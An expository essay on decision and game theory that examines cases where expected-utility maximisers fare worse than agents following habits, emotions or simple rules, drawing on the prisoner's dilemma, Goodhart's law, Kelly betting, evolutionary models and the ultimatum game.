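# When agents who maximise expected utility do worse than agents who follow habits, emotions or simple rules

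## Expected utility, habits and the score on which they are compared

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its acts will lead to. Game theory extends this to situations where the result also depends on what other agents choose. In both fields, a rational agent assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome, weights these numbers by how probable the outcomes are under each act, and chooses the act with the highest total. Both fields also contain cases in which agents who meet this standard end up with less than agents who follow habits, emotions or simple rules. Theorists disagree about what such cases prove.

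The best-known case is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who had a pair of colleagues play it a hundred times in early 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story of two suspects in separate cells, each of whom may confess or stay silent. In the general form of the game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the table, the first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

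| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose both players calculate. Each sees that defecting earns 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. So both defect and earn 1 each. Two players who cooperate out of habit, without calculating, earn 3 each.

### Calculating and not calculating

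The calculating players maximise expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. If an act leads to outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, its expected utility is p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ), where u(x) is the utility of x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* uses the example of a bet that loses €10 or wins €20 with equal probability. Its expected value is €5, so an agent who cares only about money and values every euro equally should take it.

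Utility need not measure money or pleasure. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that utilities can be assigned to outcomes for any agent whose preferences over gambles meet three conditions. The agent can compare any two gambles, and its preferences never form a cycle. No gamble is infinitely better than another. And if the agent prefers one gamble to another, mixing both with a third in the same proportion doesn't change that preference. At each decision, a maximiser picks the act that it estimates has the highest expected utility.

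In the dilemma, noise in those estimates doesn't change which choice has the higher expected utility, though it can ruin a maximiser in other settings. Treat the payoffs as utilities, and let q be the probability a player assigns to the other cooperating. Cooperating then has an expected utility of 3q, and defecting has 5q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 4q. Defecting is better by 1 + q, which is positive for every value of q. For example, a player who is 90% sure that the other will cooperate expects 2.7 from cooperating and 4.6 from defecting.

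A player's best reply is the act that gives them the most, given what the others do. Defecting is the best reply to both cooperation and defection. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium here, because either player can move from 3 to 5 by abandoning mutual cooperation, and a player who cooperates alone can move from 0 to 1 by defecting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Flood and Dresher were interested in the game because they thought it was a counterexample to the claim that Nash equilibria are the natural solutions of games. An arrangement such as taking turns to exploit one another would not have earned the players more than 3 each, since 5 and 0 average only 2.5.

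The habitual cooperators are rule-followers, which means that they act without making a fresh calculation each time. An agent with a habit repeats what it has usually done in similar situations. An agent with a heuristic follows a short procedure that uses little of the available information, such as "cooperate with anyone from the same village". An agent with an emotional rule acts on a feeling, as when guilt at the thought of betraying a partner rules out defection, or anger at a betrayal makes revenge certain, however much it harms the agent.

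One familiar defence of such rules is that calculation takes time and effort. Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" for choice that fits the information and computing power an organism has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on bounded rationality recounts that Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the theory of subjective probability, noticed a related difficulty. A person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computing cost more than the prize. This defence doesn't help the habitual cooperators, because the sum in the dilemma takes only a few seconds and the players who do it correctly are the ones who earn 1.

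"Maximiser" is a better term than "rational" for the calculating players because it describes only what they do and does not prejudge the issue. Game theory defines rational choice as maximising utility, but not everyone uses the word that way. In an experiment from *Folk standards of sound judgment*, 197 participants expected a rational person to defect in a prisoner's dilemma and 190 expected cooperation. When the question was about a "reasonable" person, 84 expected defection and 303 expected cooperation.

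### If choices define utility, nobody can lose

Some economists would say that the contrast between the two pairs is impossible as described. Their reason goes back to Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 set out to free economics from utility, which nobody could observe, and to work from choices alone. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, separates this research programme from a stronger thesis that grew out of it, that preferences in economics are just patterns in choice. On that thesis, saying that someone prefers tea to coffee means that they would pick tea when coffee is also available. The theorist assigns utilities afterwards, so that the chosen option gets the larger number.

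On this view every agent whose choices are consistent maximises utility, by definition. That includes habitual cooperators, whose cooperation shows that they rank it higher. No consistent agent can do worse by its own utility, because whatever it chose counts as the best option available. The game theorist Ken Binmore applies this to the prisoner's dilemma. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, quotes him as holding that utility theory "makes tautology" of the fact that people choose the higher payoff. On this reading, players who cooperate were never in a prisoner's dilemma, and whoever assigned them its payoffs made a mistake.

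This move leaves the theory with little content. Sugden (1991) observed that if rationality is only consistency, the term "rational-choice theory" is itself a tautology, since any theory of choice has to postulate some consistent pattern. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) complained that economists use one preference ordering to represent a person's interests, their welfare, their idea of what should be done and their actual choices. He wrote that a person with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

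A more technical problem is that neither player ever chooses between the two outcomes being compared. The two maximisers did badly because each prefers 3 each to 1 each, but Row can choose only the row and Column only the column. Hausman (2015) argues in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously* that the game represents each player as preferring the outcomes in which the other cooperates, and that behaviour cannot define such a preference. Lehtinen adds that an observer of the game sees only equilibrium play and so learns nothing about how the players rank the outcomes they never reach.

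Binmore answers that the payoffs come from simpler decisions outside the game. Row would defect if Row knew that Column had cooperated, which establishes that Row prefers 5 to 3. Row would also defect if Row knew that Column had defected, which establishes that Row prefers 1 to 0. To establish that Row prefers 3 to 1, someone has to offer Row a direct choice between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and Row would choose mutual cooperation. But once such hypothetical choices count as evidence, the maximisers can do worse by their own utility after all, because they reached mutual defection when each of them would have exchanged it for mutual cooperation.

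The theory has similar difficulty with mistakes. Beck describes Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi in the belief that it is avocado cream. If Sam's choice defines his preference, he wanted the wasabi. Anyone who thinks he got something he didn't want is judging by a standard other than his choice. Beck's opponents, among them the philosopher Johanna Thoma, reply that choices are most of the evidence economists have and that the theory lets them avoid speculating about psychology. Beck answers that economists can avoid such speculation just as well while treating preferences as mental states, if they define those states by their role in producing behaviour.

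Binmore's position includes a useful rule that whoever builds the model must put all the players' motives into the payoffs before working out what they will do. Lehtinen accepts this rule but rejects the argument from revealed preference. If the two cooperators dislike betraying people so much that they would rather have 3 with a clear conscience than 5 without one, their utilities are not those in the table. They are then also maximisers, with different tastes, so their success doesn't show that habit does better than calculation.

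Experiments constantly run into this problem because experimenters control the money but not what it means to the players. *Trust and Cooperation* points out that consistent preferences always yield some utility function, but not necessarily the one in the problem statement. *How Feeling Betrayed Affects Cooperation* notes that guilt and shame affect how people play. The economist Vernon Smith drew up precepts for making cash outweigh such feelings, including large, obvious rewards and little communication between subjects. Hodgson points out that Smith conceded these precepts cannot guarantee that preferences match the monetary rewards.

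A real comparison therefore needs a score, such as money, profit or offspring, that is fixed independently of the agents' choices. Both agents must be measured on the same score, because one person's utility scale has no fixed relation to another's. We learn little from "3 for the cooperator, 1 for the maximiser" unless both numbers measure the same thing. Anyone who claims that the maximiser did worse must also state whether it was trying to maximise that score. Someone who gives away half their income ends the year with less money than a miser, but they have not failed if they weren't trying to maximise their money.

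Peacock, in *Conclusion*, reports Sen's view that players in the prisoner's dilemma would do better by their "true" preferences if they acted on a moral rule of cooperation. If those preferences concern only the length of each player's own sentence, the score is years in prison, and the moral rule explains why the players cooperate without changing what counts as doing well.

### A bad outcome, a bad act and a bad disposition

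Even with the score settled, "the maximisers did worse" can mean that they had a bad outcome, that they acted badly, or that being a maximiser was bad for them. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

An agent who accepts the earlier bet on €10 and €20 and loses is €10 poorer than a timid neighbour who declined, but accepting was still the right choice at those odds. One unlucky result is almost no evidence about the way of choosing that led to it, so a claim that one way of choosing does worse than another has to rest on averages or on a derivation.

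Luck plays no role in the dilemma. The outcome of 1 each is bad for both players, but neither necessarily acted badly, because cooperating when the other defected would have brought 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a common view that the puzzle shows a conflict between individual and group rationality, because a group of people who each pursue their own interest may all end up worse off than a group who do not. This is a criticism of the result for the pair, and each player can accept it and still have no reason to regret their own choice.

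A disposition is a standing tendency to act in a certain way, and it should be judged by everything that follows from having it, including how others treat those who have it. In the dilemma, which disposition is better depends on how players are matched. If they meet at random and nobody can tell the types apart, maximising is better. A maximiser earns 5 against a habitual cooperator, where another cooperator would earn 3, and 1 against another maximiser, where a cooperator would earn 0. Cooperators earn 3 and maximisers earn 1 only if each type meets only its own, either because people can recognise each other's character or because something else sorts them.

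When they are sorted this way, the cooperators benefit from their disposition to cooperate, but each act of cooperation leaves the one who performs it 2 worse off, since defecting on the partner would have yielded 5 instead of 3. Definitions of rationality differ on whether such an act counts as rational because it comes from a beneficial disposition.

### Goodhart's law, and where it stops applying

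People who hear that optimising can backfire often think of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking the goal once it is optimised. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, said that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The better-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about the auditing of British universities. Parker, Parsons and Azevedo quote it in *Goodhart's Law* as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

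In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) consider a decision-maker who cannot fully observe their goal and so selects options using a proxy for it. They distinguish four ways in which the link between proxy and goal can fail.

- Regressional: selecting for a high value of an imperfect proxy also selects for the error in it. An employer who hires the applicant with the best test result is partly hiring good luck on the day of the test.
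- Extremal: selection pushes the proxy into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Wind gauges may read too low once the wind exceeds what their makers designed them for.
- Causal: the decision-maker's own intervention changes the relationship. Someone who builds many windmills where the wind is strong slows the wind.
- Adversarial: other agents with goals of their own exploit the proxy. In a story about colonial India, which may be legend, the British paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

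Each of the four variants describes a way for a maximiser to lose. In the regressional variant, an agent that always takes the option with the highest estimated value tends to take options it has overestimated. If an agent's model fits ordinary cases, the options it rates highest may be extraordinary ones, where the model is wrong. In the causal variant, a trader calculates a profit at today's price and then places an order large enough to move the price. And when an agent's target is public knowledge, others have a reason to meet the target without providing what it was meant to measure.

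Writers disagree about how far better calculation can prevent these losses. The forum post *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* argues that maximising works well enough if the agent includes all its uncertainty in the utility function. In its example, an agent has a budget of 1,000 units to spend, with diminishing returns, on variables that people may value. It knows five variables that they value and knows that they also value 100 of another 1,000, but not which ones. An agent that maximises the average of the five known variables spends 200 on each and nothing on the rest. One that maximises the expected value of the lowest of all 105 valued variables spreads its budget over nearly all the variables that people might value.

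The example covers a proxy that leaves things out. A commenter objected that it does not cover cases where relationships shift under optimisation or where acts have perverse effects. The reply was that an agent who expects such a shift can include it too. That is true, but it helps only with shifts the agent thinks of, and the post's author conceded that the model does not really handle adversaries.

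This does not apply to the prisoner's dilemma, where the payoff is stipulated to be what each player wants, not a proxy for it. The payoff measures that perfectly at every outcome, including mutual defection, where each maximiser scores 1. Neither player is aiming at the joint total, which is 6 under mutual cooperation and 2 under mutual defection, so the payoff still measures each player's aim correctly even if it is a poor proxy for that total.

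The loss here arises because two agents each maximise the true goal one act at a time, taking the other's act as given. A test that measured ability exactly would remove the employer's regressional loss, but the two maximisers would still earn 1 each even if they had perfect knowledge of the payoffs and of each other's reasoning.

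## How to check a claim that the calculating agent did worse

Whether calculating agents did worse can depend on which numbers are compared, even for the same set of events. A reader should first check that the score is something like money or offspring, which isn't defined by the agents' choices. The next check is whether the figures show an agent's own payoff, its payoff relative to a rival, or the payoff of a group. The reader also needs to know which partners each agent met, and whether the figures are averages, typical results or chances of survival.

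### Own, relative and group payoff

The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 allows three kinds of pair.

| Pair | Own payoffs | Gap between partners | Total for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two maximisers | 1 and 1 | 0 | 2 |
| A maximiser and a habitual cooperator | 5 and 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Two habitual cooperators | 3 and 3 | 0 | 6 |

A maximiser never scores less than its partner in this game. It ties with another maximiser and beats a cooperator by 5, so anyone who compares partners' scores will conclude that maximising can't do worse. Switching from defecting to cooperating always raises the pair's total payoff, so that measure always favours cooperation. If the partner defects, the player who switches loses 1 and the partner gains 4. If the partner cooperates, the player loses 2 and the partner gains 3. When the measure is a player's own payoff, whether the maximiser does worse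 depends on who its partners are.

Relative payoff is the right score when only rank or share matters, as in an election or a chess tournament. It is also the right score in natural selection, but there an agent's payoff is compared with the population average rather than with the payoff of the partner it happened to meet. A type can therefore lose every encounter with its rivals and still spread, if it meets its own kind often enough.

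### Who meets whom

Suppose a share x of a large population cooperates out of habit and the rest maximise, which in this game means defecting. If partners meet at random, x is the chance that a partner cooperates. As in the calculation for a single player, cooperators then earn 3x on average and defectors earn 1 + 4x, so defectors always earn 1 + x more. When half the population cooperates, cooperators earn 1.5 and defectors earn 3.

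If a share x of the population cooperates, the average payoff is x(3x) + (1 − x)(1 + 4x), or 1 + 3x − x², which rises from 1 when nobody cooperates to 3 when everybody does. A comparison of whole populations will therefore favour cooperators, even though defectors do better than cooperators within any one population. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Assortative Interactions* (Iyer and Killingback, 2020) defines a social dilemma as a game with at least one Nash equilibrium that is socially inefficient. Evolution can keep a population at such an equilibrium even though all its members would be better off with a different outcome.

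Partners often don't meet at random. Iyer and Killingback model this by supposing that each agent meets its own type with probability r and a random member of the population otherwise. With the payoffs above, the two types then earn:

- Cooperators: 3r + (1 − r)3x
- Defectors: r + (1 − r)(1 + 4x)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the cooperators' lead, 2r − (1 − r)(1 + x), which is positive when r is greater than (1 + x)/(3 + x). At x = 0.5 that threshold is 3/7, where both types earn about 2.14. If r is instead 0.6, cooperators earn 2.4 and defectors 1.8, although a defector still beats a cooperator by 5 to 0 whenever the two meet.

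The threshold for r rises with the cooperators' share of the population, from 1/3 when they are very rare to 1/2 when nearly everyone cooperates. Cooperators always earn more than defectors if r is above 1/2, and always earn less if it is below 1/3. Between those values, the result depends on the cooperators' share when earnings are compared. If r is 0.4, for example, cooperators earn more than defectors until they make up about a third of the population, and earn less beyond that. Selection therefore holds them at about a third, where both types earn the same.

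None of this requires agents to recognise one another. For example, two villages of equal size might have 90% and 10% cooperators, with people meeting at random and only within their own village. Defectors earn more than cooperators in both villages, 4.6 against 2.7 in the first and 1.4 against 0.3 in the second. But most cooperators live in the first village and most defectors in the second, which alone produces an r of 0.64. Across the two villages, the average cooperator therefore earns 2.46 and the average defector 1.72.

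Iyer and Killingback argue that the main explanations of how cooperation evolves, including kin selection, reciprocity and spatial networks, all work by making individuals more likely to interact with others of their own type. For example, offspring often stay close to their parents, so neighbours tend to be of the same type. *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation* calculates an index of this sorting for games between relatives, with either genetic or cultural inheritance.

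Sorting gives cooperators better partners, but defecting is still the best reply to any given partner. A maximiser who earned less at r = 0.6 could therefore fairly complain that it had worse opportunities. A maximiser could make the same complaint if someone had predicted its choice and then set its options.

### Averages and typical results

The remaining check matters even for an agent who plays alone. Suppose a bettor can repeatedly stake any fraction of their wealth at even money on an event that happens 60% of the time. Each unit staked returns 1.2 on average, so a bettor who wants the highest expected wealth stakes everything every time. Over ten rounds this multiplies expected wealth by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2. But a single loss leaves the bettor with nothing, and the chance of ten wins in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The average is high only because the few bettors who win every round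 end up with 1,024 times their starting wealth.

Smaller stakes reduce the average result but, up to a point, improve the typical one. The typical run of ten rounds has six wins and four losses.

| Stake each round | Average final wealth | Final wealth after six wins | Chance of ending ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.19 | 0 | 0.6% |
| 40% | 2.16 | 0.98 | 38% |
| 20% | 1.48 | 1.22 | 63% |

(Wealth as a multiple of the starting sum.)

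The 20% stake follows a rule that John L. Kelly published in 1956. If an agent stakes a fraction f of its wealth, a win multiplies that wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over a long run, the logarithm of wealth therefore grows by about 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f) per round. This growth is greatest when 0.6/(1 + f) equals 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. For an even-money bet won with probability p, the general formula is f = 2p − 1, as *A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game* explains.

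The Kelly bettor, who stakes 20%, and the bettor who stakes everything can both be maximisers of expected utility, with different utilities. An agent whose utility is the logarithm of wealth stakes 20%, because the expression above is that agent's expected utility. For such an agent, going from 1 to 2 is worth as much as going from 2 to 4, and ruin is infinitely bad. The comparison therefore isn't evidence against maximising expected utility, though it does show that maximising expected money usually leaves a bettor with less money than staking 20% does.

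Some writers would rather do without the utility function. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* argues for evaluating a gamble by how fast one person's wealth grows over time, rather than by an average over imaginary parallel bettors. It concedes that its formula is equivalent to the logarithmic utility that Daniel Bernoulli proposed in the eighteenth century, but objects that people free to choose any utility function can use one to justify recklessness. There is some evidence that people's choices depend on how their wealth grows. The subjects in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* chose roughly as if they had logarithmic utility when gains and losses multiplied their wealth, and linear utility when gains and losses were added to it.

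The economist Paul Samuelson thought it a mistake to make growth the goal for everyone. In *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing* (1971), he attacked the belief that, over a long enough sequence of investments, maximising growth comes close to maximising whatever utility a person has. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, he granted that someone who maximises the average logarithm of wealth will, with probability approaching one, end up richer than someone who follows Samuelson's own tastes for risk. His argument, as Ross (1999) summarises it, is that this kind of convergence is too weak to settle how anyone should behave.

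After 100 rounds of the 60% bet, the bettor who stakes everything each time is almost certainly broke. But their expected wealth is about 83 million times the starting sum, while the Kelly bettor's is about 50 times. With more rounds, the Kelly bettor becomes more certain to be ahead, but the other bettor's lead in expected wealth also grows. Someone who valued every euro equally would have no reason to switch to the Kelly strategy, though few people value money that way.

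Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, defends the Kelly rule but accepts that Samuelson's points are correct in theory. He describes a simulation in which investors start with 1,000 and make 700 bets, each returning 1.14 on average for every 1 staked. In 1,000 repetitions, the median Kelly investor finished with 17,269, and 166 finished with more than 100 times their starting sum. But 130 failed to finish ahead, and the unluckiest was left with 18. With the stakes halved, only 46 failed to finish ahead, but the median fell to 8,043. We can't tell from the theory or the simulation which of these records is better.

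The best stake depends on which score is used. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* takes the same 60% bet and divides average logarithmic growth by its standard deviation, and on that measure the best stake is zero.

### When everyone shares the same risk

The same arithmetic applies to offspring, but a single chance event can affect a whole population at once. Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, imagine animals that nest either in a valley or on a plateau. It is sunny in 75% of generations and rainy in the rest. Valley nests succeed only when it is sunny, because rain floods them, and plateau nests succeed only when it rains. A successful nest produces three offspring and a failed one produces none. The animals can't observe or predict the weather, and each picks the valley with a fixed probability f, which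 its offspring inherit.

An animal that wants as many offspring as possible should always pick the valley, which yields 2.25 on average. One that picks the valley 75% of the time, a pattern psychologists call probability matching, averages only 1.875. But if all the animals have the same weather, a line that always nests in the valley dies out the first time it rains. If a fraction f of a line nests in the valley, a sunny generation multiplies its numbers by 3f and a rainy one by 3(1 − f). Four typical generations, three sunny and one rainy, therefore multiply them by 81f³(1 − f). Probability matching (f = 0.75) grows fastest, multiplying the line by about 8.5, compared with 5.9 for f = 0.9, 5.1 for f = 0.5, and zero for f = 1.

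Brennan and Lo also ran a simulation that started each line with 10 animals.

| Chance of nesting in the valley | Generation 13 | Generation 14 | Generation 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 462 | 768 | 61,131 |
| 75% | 31,149 | 69,954 | 173,996,290 |
| 90% | 435 | 1,155 | 7,203,495 |
| 100% | 15,943,230 | 0 | 0 |

The multipliers show that each line had its own sequence of weather, so the growth rates are a better guide than the final sizes. The last row also shows how much the comparison depends on when the observer stops. After 13 generations, there were more than 500 times as many animals with the individually best behaviour as with probability matching, but one generation later the individually best behaviour had died out.

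This is close to the Kelly bet again, because a lineage that splits itself between two habitats is in effect staking only part of its wealth on the likelier one. *The Origin of Behavior* (Brennan and Lo, 2011) uses a version in which conditions are good 60% of the time. A lineage that splits 60/40 to match those odds multiplies by 1.8 in good times and 1.2 in bad, which is one and a half times the Kelly bettor's 1.2 and 0.8.

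The result holds only if the risk is shared and mistakes are severe. If each nest had its own weather, three quarters of the valley nests would succeed in every generation. The always-valley line, which takes the individually best act, would then grow by a factor of 2.25 per generation, and the matching line by 1.875. If a nest in the wrong place still yielded two offspring, the always-valley line would grow fastest even with shared weather.

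A maximiser with a different goal would not have lost. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) describes a result from Curry (2001) in which the type that takes over maximises its own offspring divided by the average of everyone else's. In the nesting example, suppose three quarters of the population are in the valley. The average is then 2.25 in the sun and 0.75 in the rain. A valley nest has a 75% chance of yielding 3/2.25 of the average, and a plateau nest has a 25% chance of yielding 3/0.75 of it. Both have an expected value of 1, so nobody gains by moving, and the population stays at the split that grows fastest. Like the bettor, the maximiser that lost was maximising something other than the quantity that decided the outcome.

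Theorists disagree about how general the effect is. Robson and Robalino report that Robatto and Szentes (2013) modelled births and deaths in continuous time, at rates that don't depend on age, and found that shared risk then carries no penalty. Robson and Samuelson (2019) showed that the penalty usually returns once fertility or mortality varies with age, as it does in any real animal.

Robson and Robalino also describe an experiment by Oprea and Robalino (2024) on whether people dislike shared risk. Subjects stacked up to 50 boxes and earned money for each one, unless a laser fired at a random height hit the stack. Playing alone, they stacked 19.5 on average, while a risk-neutral person would stack 25. They took less risk when the same laser also determined the earnings of 30 other people, even if their own choice had no effect on those people. That fits the theory, but the change was small,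 and a laboratory game is very different from the survival of a lineage.

### Surviving and outperforming

Some evolutionary results show only that non-calculating agents survive, which is a weaker claim than that they do better. In the standard example, *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* (Dekel and Scotchmer, 1992) adds a fourth strategy, D, to rock-paper-scissors. The table gives the payoff to the strategy on the left.

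| | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.1 |
| Paper | 2.35 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Scissors | 0 | 2.35 | 1 | 0.1 |
| D | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |

D is a dominated strategy, which means that some alternative earns more whatever the others do. One such alternative is picking rock, paper or scissors at random with equal chances. This earns about 1.12 against any of those three, compared with 1.1 for D, and 0.1 against D, compared with 0 for D. So no belief about the other players could make D the best choice.

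Dekel and Scotchmer then suppose that payoffs are numbers of offspring and that offspring inherit their parent's rule. Some agents inherit the rule "play D". The rest are simple maximisers, who play the best reply to what the population did in the previous period. The maximisers have the same information, so they all make the same move. If they played rock last time, they all play paper now and scissors next time.

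When two maximisers meet, they tie and earn 1 each. A D-player earns 1.1 against a maximiser. Let s be the share of the population that plays D. On average, D-players earn 1.1(1 − s) and maximisers earn 0.1s + (1 − s), so D-players earn more when s is below one half and less when it is above. The population settles at s = 1/2, where both types earn 0.55.

The maximisers correctly calculate that paper would earn 1.225 against last period's population, which was half D and half rock. They earn 0.55 because every other maximiser has also switched to paper. An agent who foresaw this would play scissors and earn 1.225, so the example depends on maximisers who never learn that others reason as they do. Dekel and Scotchmer describe this way of forming beliefs as naive and boundedly rational.

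D-players don't outperform the maximisers either, because the two types have equal payoffs at the resting point. They also make everybody worse off, since a population of maximisers alone would earn 1 each. A rule-follower that picked rock, paper or scissors at random would earn about 0.61 in this population, more than either type. Dekel and Scotchmer prove more generally that dominated strategies eventually all but disappear if agents can inherit random mixtures of strategies and the population starts with every mixture present.

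Dekel and Scotchmer also show that D can survive with no maximisers present, in a population where each agent inherits one of the four fixed strategies. A strategy spreads whenever it beats the current average, and D can do that without ever being the best. This result depends on discrete generations. Samuelson and Zhang, whom they cite, found that such strategies die out in continuous time.

*Darwinian Adverse Selection* (Kuhle 2015) makes the bolder claim that competition eliminates rational agents because they are rational. Its example is two ferries, one sound and one leaking. All the rational passengers board the sound ferry, while the irrational ones are spread over both. Some irrational passengers survive if either ferry stays afloat, but the rational ones all die if the sound ferry sinks.

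In his model, entrepreneurs choose between technologies A and B in every period. With probability P, which is more than one half, A turns out to be better and everyone who chose B goes out of business. Otherwise, everyone who chose A does. Each type of agent has a fixed probability φ of choosing A. Rational agents have φ = 1, because A gives the best chance of surviving each period. They therefore all survive or fail together, and the chance that they are still in business after t periods is Pᵗ, which falls towards zero. Any type with φ strictly between 0 and 1 has some members who choose A and others who choose B in every period, so some of them always survive.

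Suppose P is 0.9. After ten periods, a rational agent has a 35% chance of still being in business, while an agent who chooses by tossing a coin has a chance of about 0.1%. Rational agents are far more likely to survive as individuals, but Kuhle scores each type by whether it has any members left, which no agent in the model is trying to maximise.

His conclusion also holds only if there are unlimited agents of each type. With a million coin-tossers and no newcomers, about one would remain after 20 periods. After 30, the chance that any remained would be about 0.1%, compared with 4% for the rational agents. Types that choose A more often last longer, and the type with φ equal to P, which is probability matching again, typically shrinks most slowly, though any finite population in this model eventually dies out.

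Kuhle's result also depends heavily on his other assumptions, which are that there is no safe option, a wrong choice is always fatal, the same shock hits everyone, and agents never change type. He notes that his argument doesn't assume that calculating uses up resources or that agents affect one another's payoffs, as they do in the prisoner's dilemma. In a second version, the rational agents are investors who all hold the same diversified portfolio, and each irrational investor puts everything into one asset picked at random. A deep enough fall in the market bankrupts everyone who holds the portfolio, but a few of the irrational investors happen to own an asset that escaped the fall.

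Other market models give the opposite result. Norman cites Sandroni (2000) and Blume and Easley (2006), who showed that market forces lead rational traders to flourish at the expense of irrational ones under certain conditions, including that all traders are equally patient.

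## When others can see an agent's anger, honesty or loyalty

The rational entrepreneurs in Kuhle's model went out of business whether or not anyone knew how they made decisions. In bargaining and trade, however, people choose what to do partly by predicting what the other side will do, so a maximiser can lose money because others predict it correctly.

### Threats and promises from a known maximiser

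The economist Robert Frank gives an example in his book *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Jones owns a briefcase worth $200, which Smith would like to steal. If Smith takes it, Jones can get it back by going to court, but this would cost him $300 in lost earnings. If Jones cares only about money, he won't go. If Smith knows this, Jones's threat to prosecute doesn't deter him. But if Smith believes that a theft would make Jones angry enough to go to court anyway, he leaves the briefcase alone, and Jones keeps it without losing any earnings.

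Promises have the same problem. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim promises to stay silent. Both know that the victim will have no reason to keep this promise once he is free, so the kidnapper can't safely let him go. Schelling suggested that the victim confess to a crime of his own, or commit one in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper could then expose the victim if he talked, so the victim's best choice would be to stay silent.

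The confession is a commitment, meaning something that makes an agent later do what it would otherwise prefer to avoid. Contracts and deposits are also commitments when a court or a bank can enforce them. Jack Hirshleifer looked for commitments inside the agent in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987). Collins, in *Emotions*, describes how guilt can stop a person from cheating even when they would gain more by it, so others can trust them. Anger can make a person punish a cheat even when doing so leaves them worse off, so others are less likely to cheat them.

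In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) added that an emotion helps its owner only if others can detect it. A blush, for example, may reveal a lie and embarrass the liar, but people known to blush have an advantage wherever business depends on trust. If Smith can't see that Jones has a temper, he steals Jones's $200 briefcase, and Jones then spends $300 to recover it.

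### A temper in the ultimatum game

The ultimatum game shows how visible a temper must be to benefit the person who has it. A proposer offers a responder some whole number of dollars out of $10. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps the rest, but if the responder refuses, both get nothing.

A calm responder, who cares only about money, accepts any offer because even $1 is better than nothing, so a proposer who knows this offers $1 and keeps $9. A hot-tempered responder feels insulted by any offer below $4 and refuses it. If the proposer knows this, they offer $4, since keeping $6 is better than keeping nothing.

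Suppose that proposers recognise a hot-tempered responder with probability r and offer $4 when they do. Otherwise they offer $1, which the hot-tempered responder refuses. The hot-tempered responder then gets an average of 4r dollars, while the calm responder always gets $1, so the hot-tempered responder earns more on average when r exceeds 1/4. Each refusal still costs the responder $1, but the disposition can be profitable because proposers who recognise it make better offers.

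Suppose a share h of responders are hot-tempered. A proposer who can't tell whether a responder is hot-tempered earns $9(1 − h) on average by offering $1 and $6 by offering $4, so should offer $4 once h is above 1/3. Hot-tempered responders then always get $4, and calm ones get $4 except from proposers who can see that they are calm. If proposers recognise a hot temper less than a quarter of the time, hot-tempered responders therefore earn less than calm ones when hot tempers are rare, and more once over a third of responders have them.

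A responder with a temper might also take offence at a fair offer because of a clumsy phrase or a bad mood. If this happens with one $4 offer in five, the responder's average payoff falls from 4r to 3.2r, and the temper raises earnings only if proposers recognise it at least 31% of the time. If it happens with three in four, the temper never raises earnings, however often proposers recognise it.

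*The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* reports an ultimatum game that tested whether anger makes a responder's threat more credible to proposers. Each proposer saw a written threat from the responder and a film clip of an angry or a neutral face. When the responder demanded 70% of the money, proposers offered more if the face was angry. When the responder demanded an even split, the expression made no difference. This fits the theory, because people often refuse less than half, so a threat to do so is credible even with a neutral face, but a threat to refuse less than 70% needs something more to make it believable.

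The experiment shows that people respond to displays of anger, but not that the displays are honest. If a display works, people have a reason to fake it. Collins quotes Richard Nixon on his "Madman Theory", which was to make the North Vietnamese believe that he might do anything to end the war. Opponents who suspect someone is faking will assume that he is calculating and won't carry out his threat.

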